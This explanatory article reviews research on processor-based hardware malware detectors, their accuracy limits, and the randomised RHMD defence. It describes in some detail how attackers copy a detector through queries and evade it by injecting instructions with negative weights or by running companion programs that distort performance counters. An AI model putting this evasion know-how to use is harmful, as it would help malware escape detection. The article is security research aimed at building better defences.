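# Nael Abu-Ghazaleh's research on hardware malware detectors and how attackers evade them

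## The first detectors: recognising malware from processor activity

Nael Abu-Ghazaleh is a computer scientist at the University of California, Riverside, who works on computer security and high-performance computing. Since 2015 he has studied malware detectors that run inside the processor, working with Dmitry Ponomarev, a computer architecture specialist at Binghamton University, and students including Khaled Khasawneh.

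### What a hardware detector measures

A hardware malware detector is a classifier, usually built into the processor, that uses low-level execution data to predict whether a running program is malware. Classic antivirus software instead scans files for signatures, which are byte patterns from known malware. Malware authors evade signatures by making each copy rewrite its own code, and new malware has no known signature to match. The volume of new malware is also a problem. In early 2014, the testing firm AV-TEST was registering about 220,000 new malicious programs a day.

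A hardware detector measures what the processor does while a program runs, and ignores the program's file. The measured properties, called features, include the mix of instructions, the pattern of memory accesses and the number of branches taken. A password stealer with rewritten code still has to steal passwords, so it may produce processor activity similar to the original's.

The most convenient source of features is the hardware performance counter, a processor register that counts events such as cache misses or taken branches. Chip makers added these counters to help programmers tune software. A modern processor can count more than a hundred kinds of event, but only a few at a time. *Hardware Performance Counters Can Detect Malware* (Zhou, Gupta and colleagues, 2018) gives the limit as four on Intel chips and six on AMD's. Using fewer counters makes detection less accurate. In *On the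 Performance of Malware Detection Classifiers Using Hardware Performance Counters* (2026, first presented in 2024), Abolhasani Zeraatkar, Ramu and colleagues trained 18 kinds of classifier on 3,700 malicious and 3,700 benign samples. Their neural network, which can draw a curved boundary between the two classes, was right 82.3% of the time with 16 counters, 79.0% with four and 76.6% with two.

The processor already produces the signals such a detector uses, and a simple classifier needs little circuitry, so the detector can stay on all the time. A software scanner competes with other programs for processor time, so the system runs it selectively and infrequently and may miss malware that is active only in bursts.

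John Demme and colleagues showed in 2013 that the idea was feasible. Using the existing counters on Android phones with ARM chips and on Intel machines running Linux, they trained classifiers on a few variants of a malware family and could then recognise many others. They assumed that members of a family do similar things even when their code differs. They also proposed hardware changes that would let the detector run beneath the operating system, out of reach of attackers who exploit bugs in antivirus software. But they classified their recordings after the fact, and nobody had yet built a detector that classified programs while they were running.

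### Malware-Aware Processors

In *Malware-aware processors* (2015), Ozsoy, Donovick, Abu-Ghazaleh, Ponomarev and colleagues added an online detector to an open-source processor core compatible with Intel's x86 instructions. They synthesised the design for an FPGA, a chip that engineers can rewire to test a design. Because they were designing hardware, they could collect features that the standard counters did not provide. They called these features "sub-semantic", meaning that the detector needs no model of the program's purpose.

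The group's detectors work in short steps. The collection period is 10,000 committed instructions, that is, instructions whose results the processor has made final. At the end of each period the circuit passes the features x₁ … xₙ to a logistic regression, a linear classifier that adds up weighted features and compares the result with a threshold:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ₀ + θ₁x₁ + … + θₙxₙ))

Training sets the weights θ, and p is the estimated probability that the program is malware. Since p rises with the weighted sum, a circuit can skip the exponential and compare the sum with a threshold. A single period is noisy, so the detector keeps a running average over 32 consecutive decisions and flags the program only when the average crosses a preset level. That window covers 320,000 instructions, which take 0.32 milliseconds at a billion instructions a second.

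Ozsoy and colleagues used this verdict to decide which programs a slower and more accurate software scanner should check first, not to condemn a program outright. In *TWC*, the summary of a later research project, Abu-Ghazaleh, Ponomarev and Yu write that a final verdict "would require near perfect classification to be useful", and that they aim for a fast approximate one. The system might also limit a suspected program's privileges while it waits for the scanner.

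Sensitivity is the share of malware that a detector flags, and specificity is the share of normal programs that it passes. In follow-up work, the group put detectors of this kind at around 85% on both. Khasawneh became a co-author on the journal article that came next, *Hardware-Based Malware Detection Using Low-Level Architectural Features* (Ozsoy, Khasawneh and colleagues, 2016).

### Specialised detectors

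Khasawneh, Ozsoy and colleagues tried to raise those figures in a study for RAID 2015, an intrusion detection conference. They suspected that a single classifier had to cover too many kinds of malware, because a worm and a fake antivirus program have little in common. So they trained a separate detector for each of five types: backdoors, password stealers, rogues, Trojans and worms.

They collected 3,690 malicious programs found between 2011 and 2014, and 554 normal ones, including Windows system files, standard benchmarks and applications such as Acrobat Reader and Notepad++. Each ran in a virtual machine with 32-bit Windows 7 and its defences switched off, while Intel's Pin, a tool that observes a program instruction by instruction, recorded up to 15 million instructions. Even with traces that short, the recording took a small cluster several weeks. The features fell into three groups:

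- The instruction features recorded how often each category of instruction occurred, or merely whether it occurred. One version used only the 35 instructions whose frequency differed most between malware and normal programs.
- The memory features recorded the distances between the addresses a program accessed, sorted into bins.
- The architectural features counted memory reads and writes, misaligned accesses and two kinds of branch.

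Specialisation helped in most cases. The group measured detection performance by the area under the curve, a score that is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. The best specialised detectors beat the best general one by 0.09 on average. The features varied widely in usefulness. Architectural counts alone scored 0.97 on rogues but 0.56 on worms. The group inspected the weights and found that rogues took far fewer branches than normal programs and made more misaligned memory accesses, while worms resembled normal programs in every count.

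A system does not know in advance which type of malware it might face, so it has to run all five specialists, each of which detects a different type, and combine their outputs. Flagging a program whenever any specialist classified it as malware gave too many false alarms. The best method was stacking, in which a second-level classifier takes the specialists' outputs as features and learns how much weight to give each. Offline, using the whole recording, the stacked ensemble reached 95.8% sensitivity with 4% false positives. Stacking general detectors brought only a slight improvement.

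The 4% rate is somewhat uncertain because it represents only four or five mistakes. The group held back a fifth of the programs for testing, including about 111 normal ones, so each further mistake would add almost a percentage point.

In hardware, the ensemble used 2.88% of the core's logic cells and about 1.5% of its power. It also slowed the clock by 9.83%, a serious drawback because a slower clock delays every program on the machine. Nearly all of the slowdown came from collecting the memory features, and without them it fell below 2%. But the ensemble relied on those features to detect Trojans and password stealers, so dropping them would probably reduce accuracy. The group's other suggestion, spreading the collection over two clock cycles, looks more promising.

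### Why a second scanner is needed

The same study worked out what an imperfect detector is worth to the scanner behind it. Let m be the share of programs that are malware, S the sensitivity and C the specificity. The detector then flags a fraction

s = S·m + (1 − C)(1 − m)

of all programs. A scanner that picks programs at random has to examine a fraction S of them to find a fraction S of the malware. A scanner that works through the suspect list finds as much after examining only s. The ratio W = S/s is the "work advantage". It exceeds 1 whenever S + C exceeds 1, and when malware is rare it approaches S/(1 − C). For the offline ensemble that is 0.958/0.04, or about 24.

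In live detection, where the detector sees only a moving window, the group reported an 11-fold reduction in scanning work and detection 6.6 times faster on average when malware is rare. Working backwards from these figures with the group's formulas gives a sensitivity of about 93% and a false-positive rate of 8% to 9%, roughly double the rate on recorded traces.

Suppose that one program in 1,000 is malware, and take the better, offline figures. Among 100,000 programs the detector would sort them like this:

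| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware | 96 | 4 | 100 |
| Normal programs | 3,996 | 95,904 | 99,900 |
| All programs | 4,092 | 95,908 | 100,000 |

Only about 2.3% of the flagged programs are malicious, so a detector that deleted whatever it flagged would destroy some forty legitimate programs for each piece of malware. The same detector is very good for ordering a scanner's queue, because the scanner finds 96 of the 100 malicious programs after checking about 4% of the total. With the online rates, only roughly 1% of the flagged programs are malicious, but the detector is still useful for deciding what to scan first and unsuitable for deleting programs automatically.

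The model assumes that the software scanner never makes mistakes and that S is fixed, but attackers have good reason to lower S. Malware that the detector doesn't flag goes to the back of the queue, and if the scanner only has time for flagged programs, it never examines that malware. In 2017 Abu-Ghazaleh's group showed that malware could be altered to avoid being flagged.

### Can processor activity reveal malware at all?

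When the RAID programme committee accepted the ensemble study, its public review called the results promising but not definitive. The committee asked how the hardware would separate the features of several programs running at once, why such low-level features work, and how easily an attacker could bypass them. The group had openly left the second question to future research. Taking few branches is not in itself malicious, and nothing obvious stops a malware author from adding more.

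Zhou and colleagues made the broadest criticism, arguing that there is no causal link between low-level events and malicious intent. The processor performs the same operations when ransomware encrypts a victim's files as when a careful user encrypts private ones. The two cases differ in who holds the key, which the processor's counters don't record.

Zhou and colleagues backed the argument with an experiment on physical machines, running 962 malicious and 962 normal programs 32 times each and recording six events. They split the data in two ways. The first, which some earlier researchers had used, let recordings of the same program appear in both the training and the test data. This is unrealistic because a classifier could recognise a program from the training data by its fingerprint. The second tested only on unseen programs. On that test, their best classifier caught 78.4% of the malware,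 and 84.4% of what it flagged was malicious. Their neural network caught only 22% of the malware.

In the last test, they hid ransomware inside Notepad++, where it encrypted one picture every five seconds. Five of the six classifiers missed it entirely, apparently because the editor's normal activity masked the encryption. This is the most damaging result for the detectors, because an attacker can hide malware in a legitimate program without knowing anything about the classifier.

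The rest of the evidence is too weak to support their claim that counters "cannot distinguish" the two classes. When they repeated the whole procedure 1,000 times, the best classifier's average score was almost the same on the realistic split (83.6%) as on the unrealistic one (83.8%), although the results varied more from run to run. The classifier's figures imply a false-positive rate of about 14.5%, which would flag some 190 of the 1,323 executable files in a standard Windows 7 installation, too many for it to decide on its own which programs are malware. It still has some use, because the two-level formula gives a work advantage above 5 with the same figures when malware is rare.

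Zhou and colleagues also criticised the Riverside and Binghamton studies for using Pin and virtual machines, and for doing too little cross-validation, which means repeating a test on different divisions of the data. The objection about cross-validation is fair. The complaint that Pin is too slow for constant use seems irrelevant, since the group used it to gather training data and intended to use a circuit instead in a real processor. According to Zhou and colleagues' own table, the group had kept training and test programs separate.

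The counters themselves are also open to doubt. In the survey *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge"), Das, Werner and colleagues point out that two identical runs of a program can give different counts, because interrupts and other programs disturb them. Of 41 security papers that relied on counters, only four acknowledged the problem. They also tested how much careless measurement matters. Counters record events from whichever program is running, so unless the system saves their values each time it switches programs, one program's events are included in another's record. One malware sample went through 11,735 switches in a minute, enough to spoil about 15% of its data. Saving the values properly raised the average score for telling malware from normal programs only from 87% to 89%, but for some families the gain was over 20 points.

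Even with careful measurement, Das and colleagues found that detection using counters confused malware and Internet Explorer too often for practical use, and judged counters "too fragile to be used as the sole source of features". It is less clear how far this applies to the group's own design. A circuit that records committed instructions directly avoids some of the noise, but it still has to keep programs apart, as the RAID reviewers had noticed. Zhu, Yarom and colleagues (2024) raised similar doubts in *SoK* about using counters to spot cache side-channel attacks, which steal secrets through traces left in shared processor memory. They concluded that most of the promising results were unlikely to carry over to realistic use.

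### Replies and commercial use

The critics changed how others work. Zhou, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *A Cautionary Tale about Detecting Malware Using Hardware Performance Counters*, repeated their case but added that many researchers had since avoided the faults they named. Supporters of the method responded by pointing to products. KAUST's *Hardware-based Malware Detectors Actually Work* (2022) traces the method from university research to RADICS, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, where it helped to protect power grids, and then to Intel's Threat Detection Technology. Intel's system uses performance counters, and Microsoft Defender for Endpoint, a security product for organisations, uses Intel's system. Adoption on that scale is good evidence that the signal is useful, but it does not show how often the detectors make mistakes. Using the counters as one signal within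 a larger security product is also close to the supporting role that Ozsoy and colleagues had proposed in 2015.

Researchers still assume that a hardware detector passes flagged programs to a software check. *Silent Blindness* (Abolhasani Zeraatkar, Shabani Kamran and colleagues, October 2026) therefore treats a false alarm as extra work and a miss as a security failure. It simulates what happens when the detector's circuitry breaks or an attacker damages it. Simple linear classifiers keep the overhead of hardware detection low, but they rely on a handful of weights. In one linear detector with four counters, a single flipped bit reduced the share of malware caught to zero. Decision trees, which spread their logic over many comparisons, mostly held up better, though the worst single fault in one of them cut detection from 97.0% to 36.9%.

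## The 2017 experiments: copying a detector and evading it

The RAID reviewers had asked how easily an attacker could bypass such low-level features. Two years later, Khasawneh, Abu-Ghazaleh and colleagues attacked detectors like their own in *RHMD*, a 2017 paper for the computer architecture conference MICRO. The attacker first trains a copy of the detector, then uses the copy to work out what harmless activity to add to the malware.

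### What the attacker can do

The attacker in the study has a machine with a detector similar to the victim's, and can run any program on that machine to see whether the detector flags it. This is realistic for a detector built into a processor that anyone can buy. The attacker sees only the detector's decision, not the probability behind it. This makes the task harder, because a change that moves a program closer to the threshold may not change the decision.

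The attacker doesn't know the victim's training data, collection period, type of classifier or feature, but the study assumes the attacker has a list of candidate features that includes the right one. This assumption slightly favors the attacker, since a chip maker might keep an unusual feature secret. The ability to query the detector matters even more. Without it, the group notes, the problem becomes NP-hard, which means no known method solves every case efficiently.

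The group also assumed that the attacker wants the malware to stay fast. An attacker with unlimited time could take a normal program and insert one malicious instruction after every 10,000 normal ones. A collection period of 10,000 instructions would then contain at most one malicious instruction, and its features would be nearly identical to those of the normal program. No detector that judges programs by their overall activity could flag the malware without also flagging the normal program. But malicious work that normally takes one second would take nearly three hours.

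Some malware can work slowly, as the ransomware that Zhou and colleagues hid inside Notepad++ did. Spam and click-fraud programs can't, because they earn money in proportion to the work they do, and neither can side-channel attacks, which have to act at the right moment. For the attack experiments, assuming that malware must work quickly is conservative, because an attacker who can hide fast malware can hide slow malware too. The assumption matters more for defences, because a defence tested only against fast malware offers no guarantee against slow malware.

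The group used 3,000 malicious Windows programs and 554 normal ones, recorded much as in the ensemble study. The victim's detector was trained on 60% of the programs. The attacker had 20% for training the copy and 20% for testing, and every set contained all the types of malware. The attacker had only about 600 malicious and 111 normal programs to train on, but a full recording of 15 million instructions contains 1,500 collection periods. Using the same collection of programs for both sides probably made the copies look a little better than they would in a real attack, where the attacker would have to gather samples independently.

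### Copying the detector

To copy a detector, the attacker runs a set of programs, records the detector's decisions and trains a new classifier to reproduce them, including the wrong ones. If the detector mistakes a text editor for a worm, a good copy makes the same mistake. The group therefore scored each copy by how often it agreed with the original on programs that neither had trained on.

An attacker can use the same score to find the victim's settings. In the group's test, the victim used instruction features and a collection period of 10,000 instructions. The group trained copies with periods from 5,000 to 19,000 instructions, using three types of classifier, and all three types agreed most with the victim at 10,000. With the period fixed at 10,000, copies that used instruction features agreed with the victim more than copies that used memory or architectural features. A wrong guess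 lowers the agreement because the copy lacks some of the information that the victim's decisions depend on. In each experiment, the attacker knew one setting and searched for the other, but an attacker could search for both by trying every combination.

With both settings right, an attacker could make a copy with no errors on the test programs. A neural network copied the logistic regression detectors with less than 1% error for all three groups of features, as learning theory predicts for a detector whose answers never vary. It copied neural network detectors somewhat less accurately, because their boundaries are more complicated. Logistic regression copied those poorly, since a linear classifier can't reproduce a curved boundary. An attacker who doesn't know the detector's type should therefore choose the neural network, which is the more flexible classifier.

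In *Stochastic-HMDs*, Islam, Alouani and Khasawneh (2021) also copied a neural network detector with under 1% error. Their copy had the same number of layers and neurons as the original, which a real attacker might not know.

### Why harmless activity lowers the score

The weights of the copy show which activity counts as evidence of malware and which counts against it. Take an invented detector with two features, A and B, which are the shares of a program's activity made up of two kinds of event:

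score = 4A − 3B − 0.5

A positive score means malware. On a graph with axes A and B, the points with a score of zero form a straight line, with malware on one side and normal programs on the other. A malicious program with A = 0.5 and B = 0.2 scores 2 − 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.9, so the detector flags it.

The attacker can't remove the A events, because the malware needs them, but can add B events that do nothing. Suppose the attacker adds 26 B events for every 100 events in the original program. A falls from 50 out of 100 to 50 out of 126, or about 0.397, and B rises from 20 out of 100 to 46 out of 126, or about 0.365. The score drops to about −0.008 and the program passes, although it still does everything it did before.

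The attack needs few added events only because the attacker knows to add B events. Events of neither kind would also dilute the malware, but the attacker would have to add 181 for every 100 of the malware's own events to push the score below zero. Adding A and B events in equal numbers would never work, because the score would stay positive however many the attacker added.

Spammers could use the same trick more than twenty years ago by padding messages with "good words" typical of legitimate email. Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, attribute the weakness to detectors that add up evidence, so that enough innocent evidence outweighs incriminating evidence. They built an Android malware detector whose score cannot fall when an attacker adds features, and none of the five families of attack they tried could evade it. Their method would be hard to apply to the 2017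 hardware detectors. It uses a list of the features present in an app, where adding one feature leaves the others in place. In a running program, adding B events lowers the share of A events.

### How well evasion worked

Khasawneh and colleagues first added instructions at random, which did not help the malware evade detection. They then added the kind of instruction that had the most negative weight in their copy of the detector. Adding the smallest amount they tried let most of the malware evade a logistic regression detector, and made the programs about 10% larger and 10% slower.

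A neural network has no single weight for each feature, so the group estimated one by combining the weights along every path from the feature to the output. The estimate is approximate because the network's decision boundary is curved, so a feature's effect varies from program to program. This made evasion slightly less effective, but with twice as many injected instructions, the malware still evaded the neural network 80% of the time.

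The group also tried spreading the added instructions over several kinds with negative weights. Malware designed using the copy then evaded the victim detector almost as often as malware designed using the victim's real weights. Keeping the weights secret therefore gives little protection if attackers can query the detector.

In the 2021 experiment, Islam and colleagues cut the share of malware that a neural network detector caught from around 92% to around 24%, using only the smallest dose. Khasawneh worked on both studies, so this is not independent confirmation, but it shows how evasion affects a detector used only to decide what a software scanner checks first. The detector passed 93% of normal programs. By the formula for work advantage, when malware is rare, scanning the programs it flagged would be about 13 times as productive as random scanning before the attack and about 3.4 times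 afterwards. The detector's list would still help, but about three-quarters of the malware would be missing from it.

The 2017 experiments had two limits. The group didn't have the malware's source code, so it altered the programs as they ran in the laboratory and did not produce finished evasive files. It also tested evasion only on instruction features. It expected that attackers could manipulate memory patterns in a similar way, but warned that they might not be able to control architectural events directly.

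### A different attack on performance counters

Another team soon showed that an attacker can control some of those events quite precisely. In *Adversarial Attack on Microarchitectural Events based Malware Detectors*, Pudukotai Dinakarrao, Amberkar and colleagues (2019) did this without changing the malware's code. They ran a harmless program alongside it to generate extra cache and branch events, so that the combined counts would match a pattern worked out in advance on a copy of the detector. On average, the counts came within 3% of that pattern.

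Under the attack, the accuracy of the team's neural network detector fell from 82.76% to 18.04%, and the share of malware it caught fell from 83% to 18%. The team had designed the attack with a neural network, but it also worked on a logistic regression detector, whose accuracy dropped to 5.1%.

An accuracy of 18% is far worse than guessing would normally achieve. The team reached it by making malware look normal and normal programs look malicious, because it wanted to destroy trust in the detector as well as hide malware. The figure therefore cannot be compared with the 2017 results, which concern only missed malware.

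The size of the effect is also somewhat uncertain because the published figures are inconsistent. After the attack, 45% of the flagged programs were malicious and the detector caught 18% of the malware. F1, the standard score that combines these two rates, should be about 26%, but the paper reports 10%. The attack also depends on the detector adding the malware's counts to its companion's, so a detector that counted them separately might be harder to evade.

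### Retraining the detector

Antivirus companies update their signatures when new malware appears. The equivalent for a hardware detector is to retrain it with evasive malware added to the training data. Khasawneh and colleagues tried this with evasive samples making up as much as 25% of the malware in the training set. As that share rose, logistic regression caught more of the evasive malware but missed more of the ordinary malware. Its accuracy on normal programs did not fall.

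The invented detector shows why a linear classifier has this problem. Suppose a normal program has A = 0.35 and B = 0.44, so it scores −0.42 and passes. If the attacker adds 100 B events for every 100 events in the original malware, the malware moves to A = 0.25 and B = 0.60. On the graph, the normal program lies on the line between the original malware and the padded version. Any linear detector that flags both versions must also flag everything between them, so no linear detector can classify all three programs correctly. A neural network can, because its boundary can curve around the normal program.

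The neural network in the 2017 study did adapt to evasive malware. When even a small share of its training samples were evasive, it detected evasive malware with high accuracy, and its accuracy on ordinary malware and normal programs did not fall.

Later results show a similar contrast between linear detectors and neural networks. In *Beyond Conventional Defenses* (2024), Zhangying He, Homayoun and Sayadi attacked several detectors by altering the counter values directly, then retrained them. Logistic regression, a linear detector, caught 88% of malware before the attack and 48% during it. Retraining brought it back to 88%, but its false-positive rate rose from 15% before the attack to 26%. A simple layered neural network went from 94% to 49% and then to 97%, while its false-positive rate barely changed, from 9% to 10%. Retraining the linear detector had a drawback in the 2017 experiments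 too, but here the drawback was more false alarms on normal programs.

In *HMD-Hardener* (2021), Dhavlle, Shukla and colleagues, whose team overlapped with the one behind the 2019 attack, again used a companion program to distort the counts. They reported that the program cut the detector's accuracy from 82% to 18.1%, and that training on adversarial examples restored it to 81.2%.

If the test reused the attack that supplied the training examples, the 81.2% result shows only that the retrained detector can recognise a known attack. A real attacker would copy the retrained detector and design a new attack against it. The abstract of *HMD-Hardener* mentions no test against such an attack, and He and colleagues report none for their own detectors.

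Recent work on software detectors suggests that retraining can help against an unfamiliar attacker, but not reliably. In the Android experiments of *REPLICANT* (2026), detectors resisted an unfamiliar attack better if they had been trained on a wide variety of evasive samples. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) studies detectors that adapt as malware changes over time. It finds that adversarial training made them only marginally more robust to changes to the program files themselves, and much worse at detecting unaltered malware.

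In further rounds, the 2017 group copied the retrained neural network, produced new malware to evade it and retrained it again, keeping the malware from earlier rounds in the training set. Each retrained detector caught the previous generation of evasive malware but missed the new malware designed to evade it.

The group had expected that either the detector would stop working or its boundary would tighten until malware could no longer get past. They wrote in the paper that the "second outcome occurred", but this seems to be a slip, because they went on to describe the detector failing. After seven generations, they could no longer train the network to separate malware from normal programs.

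Khasawneh and colleagues offered two explanations. One is that the instruction mix doesn't carry enough information, so an attacker can make malware resemble normal programs as closely as necessary. In that case, a better classifier using the same feature wouldn't help. The defender's main consolation would be that the malware became slower with each generation, and the attacker might have given up before the seventh.

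The other explanation is that the network was too simple to represent the boundary after so many kinds of evasive malware had accumulated, just as logistic regression had been after one round. This is plausible because the network had a single hidden layer with only as many neurons as there were features. A larger network might have lasted longer, though it would have needed more circuitry. Training one on the seventh generation's data would have helped decide between the two explanations, but the group did not report such a test.

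## RHMD: switching among detectors at random

Each retrained detector always gave the same answer to the same activity, so an attacker could copy it too. Khasawneh and colleagues therefore proposed the resilient hardware malware detector (RHMD), whose answers vary. It picks one classifier at random for each decision from a pool of simple classifiers, called base detectors.

### How the switching works

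The base detectors differ in which of the three groups of features they use, and they can also differ in collection period, which is either the usual 10,000 or 5,000. For each decision, RHMD picks one base detector at random, with equal probability. It then averages the decisions from many periods, as the group's earlier detectors did. A program whose activity never changes may pass in one period and fail in the next, and the attacker can't predict which periods it will pass.

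The group's 2015 ensemble also used several detectors, but it ran all of them every time and combined their outputs by a fixed rule, so an attacker can copy it as if it were one complicated detector. Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues point out in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (2020) that the losing side has no effect on the result of a majority vote, whereas random drawing gives every classifier a fixed share of the decisions. Malware that fools two detectors out of three always passes a majority vote, but under random drawing the third detector still checks it a third of the time.

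### Copying and evasion in the experiments

The group tested pools of two, three, four and six base detectors. The pools of two and three had one detector per feature, all with the same period. The pools of four and six added a second detector for each feature, with a different period. The attacker tried to copy each pool, first with classifiers each trained on one feature, then with classifiers trained on all the pool's features together.

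The attacker's copies became less accurate as the pool grew, even with the features combined. With six base detectors, the copy made errors about 25% of the time, while the best copies of single detectors made almost none. The group then used its copies to design evasive malware, adding up to ten instructions at each injection point. RHMD caught this malware again, and the more varied pools resisted evasion better.

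The attacker might have done better with a neural network, which had worked best for copying single detectors. The group reported building its copies only with logistic regression, decision trees and support vector machines.

It is also unclear how much of the resistance to evasion came from the random switching. The attack targeted the instruction mix. Added instructions that don't access memory leave the distances between memory accesses unchanged, so a memory detector might catch the padded malware even without random switching. A fixed vote among the same base detectors would have been a useful comparison, but the study doesn't include one.

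Memarzadehsaghezi, Madani and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Ensemble of Selectively Strengthened and Augmented Predictors*, tested a design similar to RHMD, with and without random selection. They trained ten classifiers on different subsets of the features and, in the random version, selected about a third of them for each query. An attack that always worked against a single classifier succeeded 32.5% of the time with random selection and 35.6% without it. Random selection had a larger effect on the number of queries the attack needed. The attack took more queries than it had against the single classifier in 78% of cases with random selection and 66% without it. These results suggest that most of the protection came from having varied classifiers, but the test used 600 artificial data points, so it is weak evidence about malware.

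### What RHMD costs

The group added a pool of three base detectors, one for each feature, to an open-source processor core. This increased the core's area by 1.72% and its power use by 0.78%. Adding detectors with a second collection period would require little extra hardware, because detectors that use the same feature can share nearly all their circuitry and need only separate weights. The group didn't report the effect on clock speed, which had been the main drawback of the 2015 ensemble. Most of that effect came from collecting memory features, which RHMD also does.

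RHMD is also less accurate than its best base detector when nobody is attacking. It uses each base detector equally often, so its accuracy on single decisions is the average of theirs. If three base detectors were right 90%, 85% and 80% of the time, RHMD would be right 85% of the time, five points less than the best one alone.

Khasawneh and colleagues deliberately accepted this loss. They recommended several simple base detectors of modest accuracy over a single sophisticated one, because highly accurate detectors rarely disagree and so do little to hinder an attacker. They relied on averaging over many periods to recover accuracy for the whole program.

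### Why attackers can copy a fixed detector

The theory behind RHMD comes from *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings* (Vorobeychik and Li, 2014), which starts from a standard definition of learning. A family of classifiers, such as all logistic regressions on a given feature, is learnable if some algorithm, given enough examples, will very probably find a member almost as accurate as the best one. It is efficiently learnable if the examples and computing time needed grow only moderately as the required accuracy rises.

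Their first theorem states that if a defender can efficiently learn a detector, an attacker can efficiently copy it. In the proof, the attacker labels examples with the detector's own decisions, as in the 2017 experiments. The detector belongs to the family and matches all of those labels, so the best member of the family has zero error. The algorithm that trained the detector will therefore find a copy whose error is as close to zero as the attacker wants.

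A more complex detector may require more examples, but the attacker still succeeds eventually. The attacker must know the right family, meaning the type of classifier and the feature, but the 2017 experiments showed that an attacker can find suitable settings by trial and error.

### How much error switching causes

No fixed copy can fully match a detector that gives different answers to the same input. Suppose RHMD has two base detectors and draws the first with probability p. Let Δ be their disagreement, the share of inputs on which they give different answers. Where they agree, the draw doesn't matter and a copy can always be right. Where they disagree, the copy has to side with one of them, and it is wrong whenever RHMD draws the other. The attacker does best by siding with the detector that RHMD draws more often, which gives:

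lowest copying error = Δ × min(p, 1 − p)

Choosing each detector with equal probability makes this as large as possible, at Δ/2. Vorobeychik and Li tried it on Enron emails, training one classifier on half of the features and a second on the other half. Switching between them made copying less accurate, but the advantage faded when the defender had more training data, because both classifiers became more accurate and therefore more alike.

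Khasawneh and colleagues give an example with an even draw between detectors whose error rates are 0.2 and 0.1. They put the attacker's error between 0.15 and 0.4, but 0.15 is actually the highest value it can take. With only two possible answers, the detectors disagree exactly when one is right and the other wrong. If b is the share of inputs that both get wrong, then Δ = 0.2 + 0.1 − 2b. The value of b can't exceed 0.1, the smaller error rate, so Δ lies between 0.1 and 0.3:

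| How the errors overlap | Both wrong (b) | Disagreement (Δ) | Attacker's lowest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| As often as chance predicts | 0.02 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| As much as possible | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

The paper's lower bound therefore assumes that the two detectors never make the same mistake, which is unlikely because some malware behaves like normal software. The upper figure of 0.4 comes from a general limit of twice the larger error rate, and an attacker can always do much better than that.

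An attacker who knows which programs are malware can use the true answers as a copy of RHMD. This copy differs from RHMD only when RHMD is wrong, so the lowest copying error cannot exceed RHMD's own average error, 0.15 in the example. By the same reasoning, the 25% copying error measured with six base detectors means that either those detectors were wrong in at least a quarter of individual periods on average, or a better copy was possible.

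### Larger pools

For larger pools, Vorobeychik and Li consider an attacker who copies just one base detector. If the attacker copies detector i, the copy is wrong whenever RHMD draws another detector j that disagrees with it. Choosing the best detector to copy gives an error of:

minᵢ Σⱼ≠ᵢ pⱼΔᵢⱼ

Their theorem shows that an attacker can achieve this error, but it doesn't rule out an attacker doing better. They note that the formula is exact only for two detectors, but the RHMD paper uses it as a lower bound for pools of any size.

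A small example, which appears in neither paper, shows the difference. Suppose RHMD picks among three base detectors with equal probability, and each detector disagrees with the other two on 10% of inputs. Any two detectors then disagree on 20% of inputs, so an attacker who copies one of them has an error of ⅓ × 0.2 + ⅓ × 0.2, or about 0.133. Copying the majority vote lowers the error to 0.10, because that copy is wrong only when one detector disagrees with the other two (30% of inputs) and RHMD picks that detector (a third of the time).

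Khasawneh and colleagues partly anticipated this. They compare RHMD with copies of the same types as its base detectors, and argue that learning a more complex boundary would take exponentially more examples. That seems to underestimate an attacker facing a small pool, because a vote among three linear detectors has only about three times as many weights as one of them. In a larger pool, switching still guarantees some copying error whenever the base detectors disagree, but the formula can overstate that error.

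### From copying to evasion

An attacker with a poor copy of RHMD may still evade it, because they only need to find one version of the malware that all the base detectors classify as normal, which doesn't require predicting RHMD's output for every program. Khasawneh and colleagues argued that finding such a version by guesswork is hard, because the region that every detector classifies as normal shrinks as the pool becomes more varied. The malware also has to stay in that region from one period to the next.

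RHMD is much easier to evade if the attacker knows exactly which base detectors are in the pool. The group confirmed that such an attacker could succeed by dealing with each detector in turn. The overhead was high because the malware needed added instructions for every detector, and the group excluded this case from its threat model. As a remedy, it suggested preparing a large set of features and periods and using a random subset at any given time so that the pool keeps changing, but it left this to future research. Changing the periods should take few extra resources, but each additional feature needs its own collection circuitry.

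Vorobeychik and Li had already noted that an attacker who knows the true classes and the families of classifiers could look for an input that fools every detector. Such an input works no matter how likely the defender is to draw each detector. They also studied a weaker targeted attack, in which the attacker picks an input that fools one of two detectors. If the defender draws the other detector, the attack still succeeds with probability 1 − Δ.

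In that model, the defender does best by choosing each detector with equal probability, even if one is much more accurate. The attack then succeeds with probability 1 − Δ/2, where Δ is the largest possible disagreement between the detectors. In the RHMD example, Δ is 0.3, so the attack would still work 85% of the time. By this formula, less accurate detectors are safer because they can disagree more, but Vorobeychik and Li warned against taking that as advice to use bad detectors.

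But they conclude that switching usually doesn't help against indiscriminate attacks, which alter a broad range of inputs without selecting particular ones. These attacks do similar damage whichever detector the defender draws, so the defender should normally just use the more accurate one. The 2017 attack was closer to the targeted kind, since it altered malware to get past a particular detector. A company facing large amounts of ordinary malware might gain less from RHMD than one facing criminals who tailor their malware to its defences.

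### Later research on randomised classifiers

Later researchers studied the question mostly with image classifiers, where an attacker makes small changes to a picture to make the classifier mislabel it. Pinot and colleagues proved that for any fixed classifier, some random mixture of classifiers performs better against the worst attack, provided that the attacker faces a penalty for attacking. They paired a classifier with a second one trained to resist the best attack on the first. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures, their mixture was right 55% of the time under attack, compared with 42% for a single classifier with adversarial training (training on attacked pictures).

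The improvement disappeared under a better attack. In *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022), Dbouk and Shanbhag showed that the standard test attack targeted a kind of average of the two classifiers, and that a change designed to fool the average may fool neither. Their attack takes the classifiers in turn and keeps a change only if it doesn't raise the mixture's expected accuracy. For one type of network, the mixture's accuracy fell from 61.1% under the old attack to 40.7% under the new one, below the 45.7% of a single adversarially trained classifier.

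This matters for RHMD because the group's main evasion test also used a single copy of the whole pool. When the group successfully evaded a known pool, it attacked the base detectors one by one, much as Dbouk and Shanbhag did.

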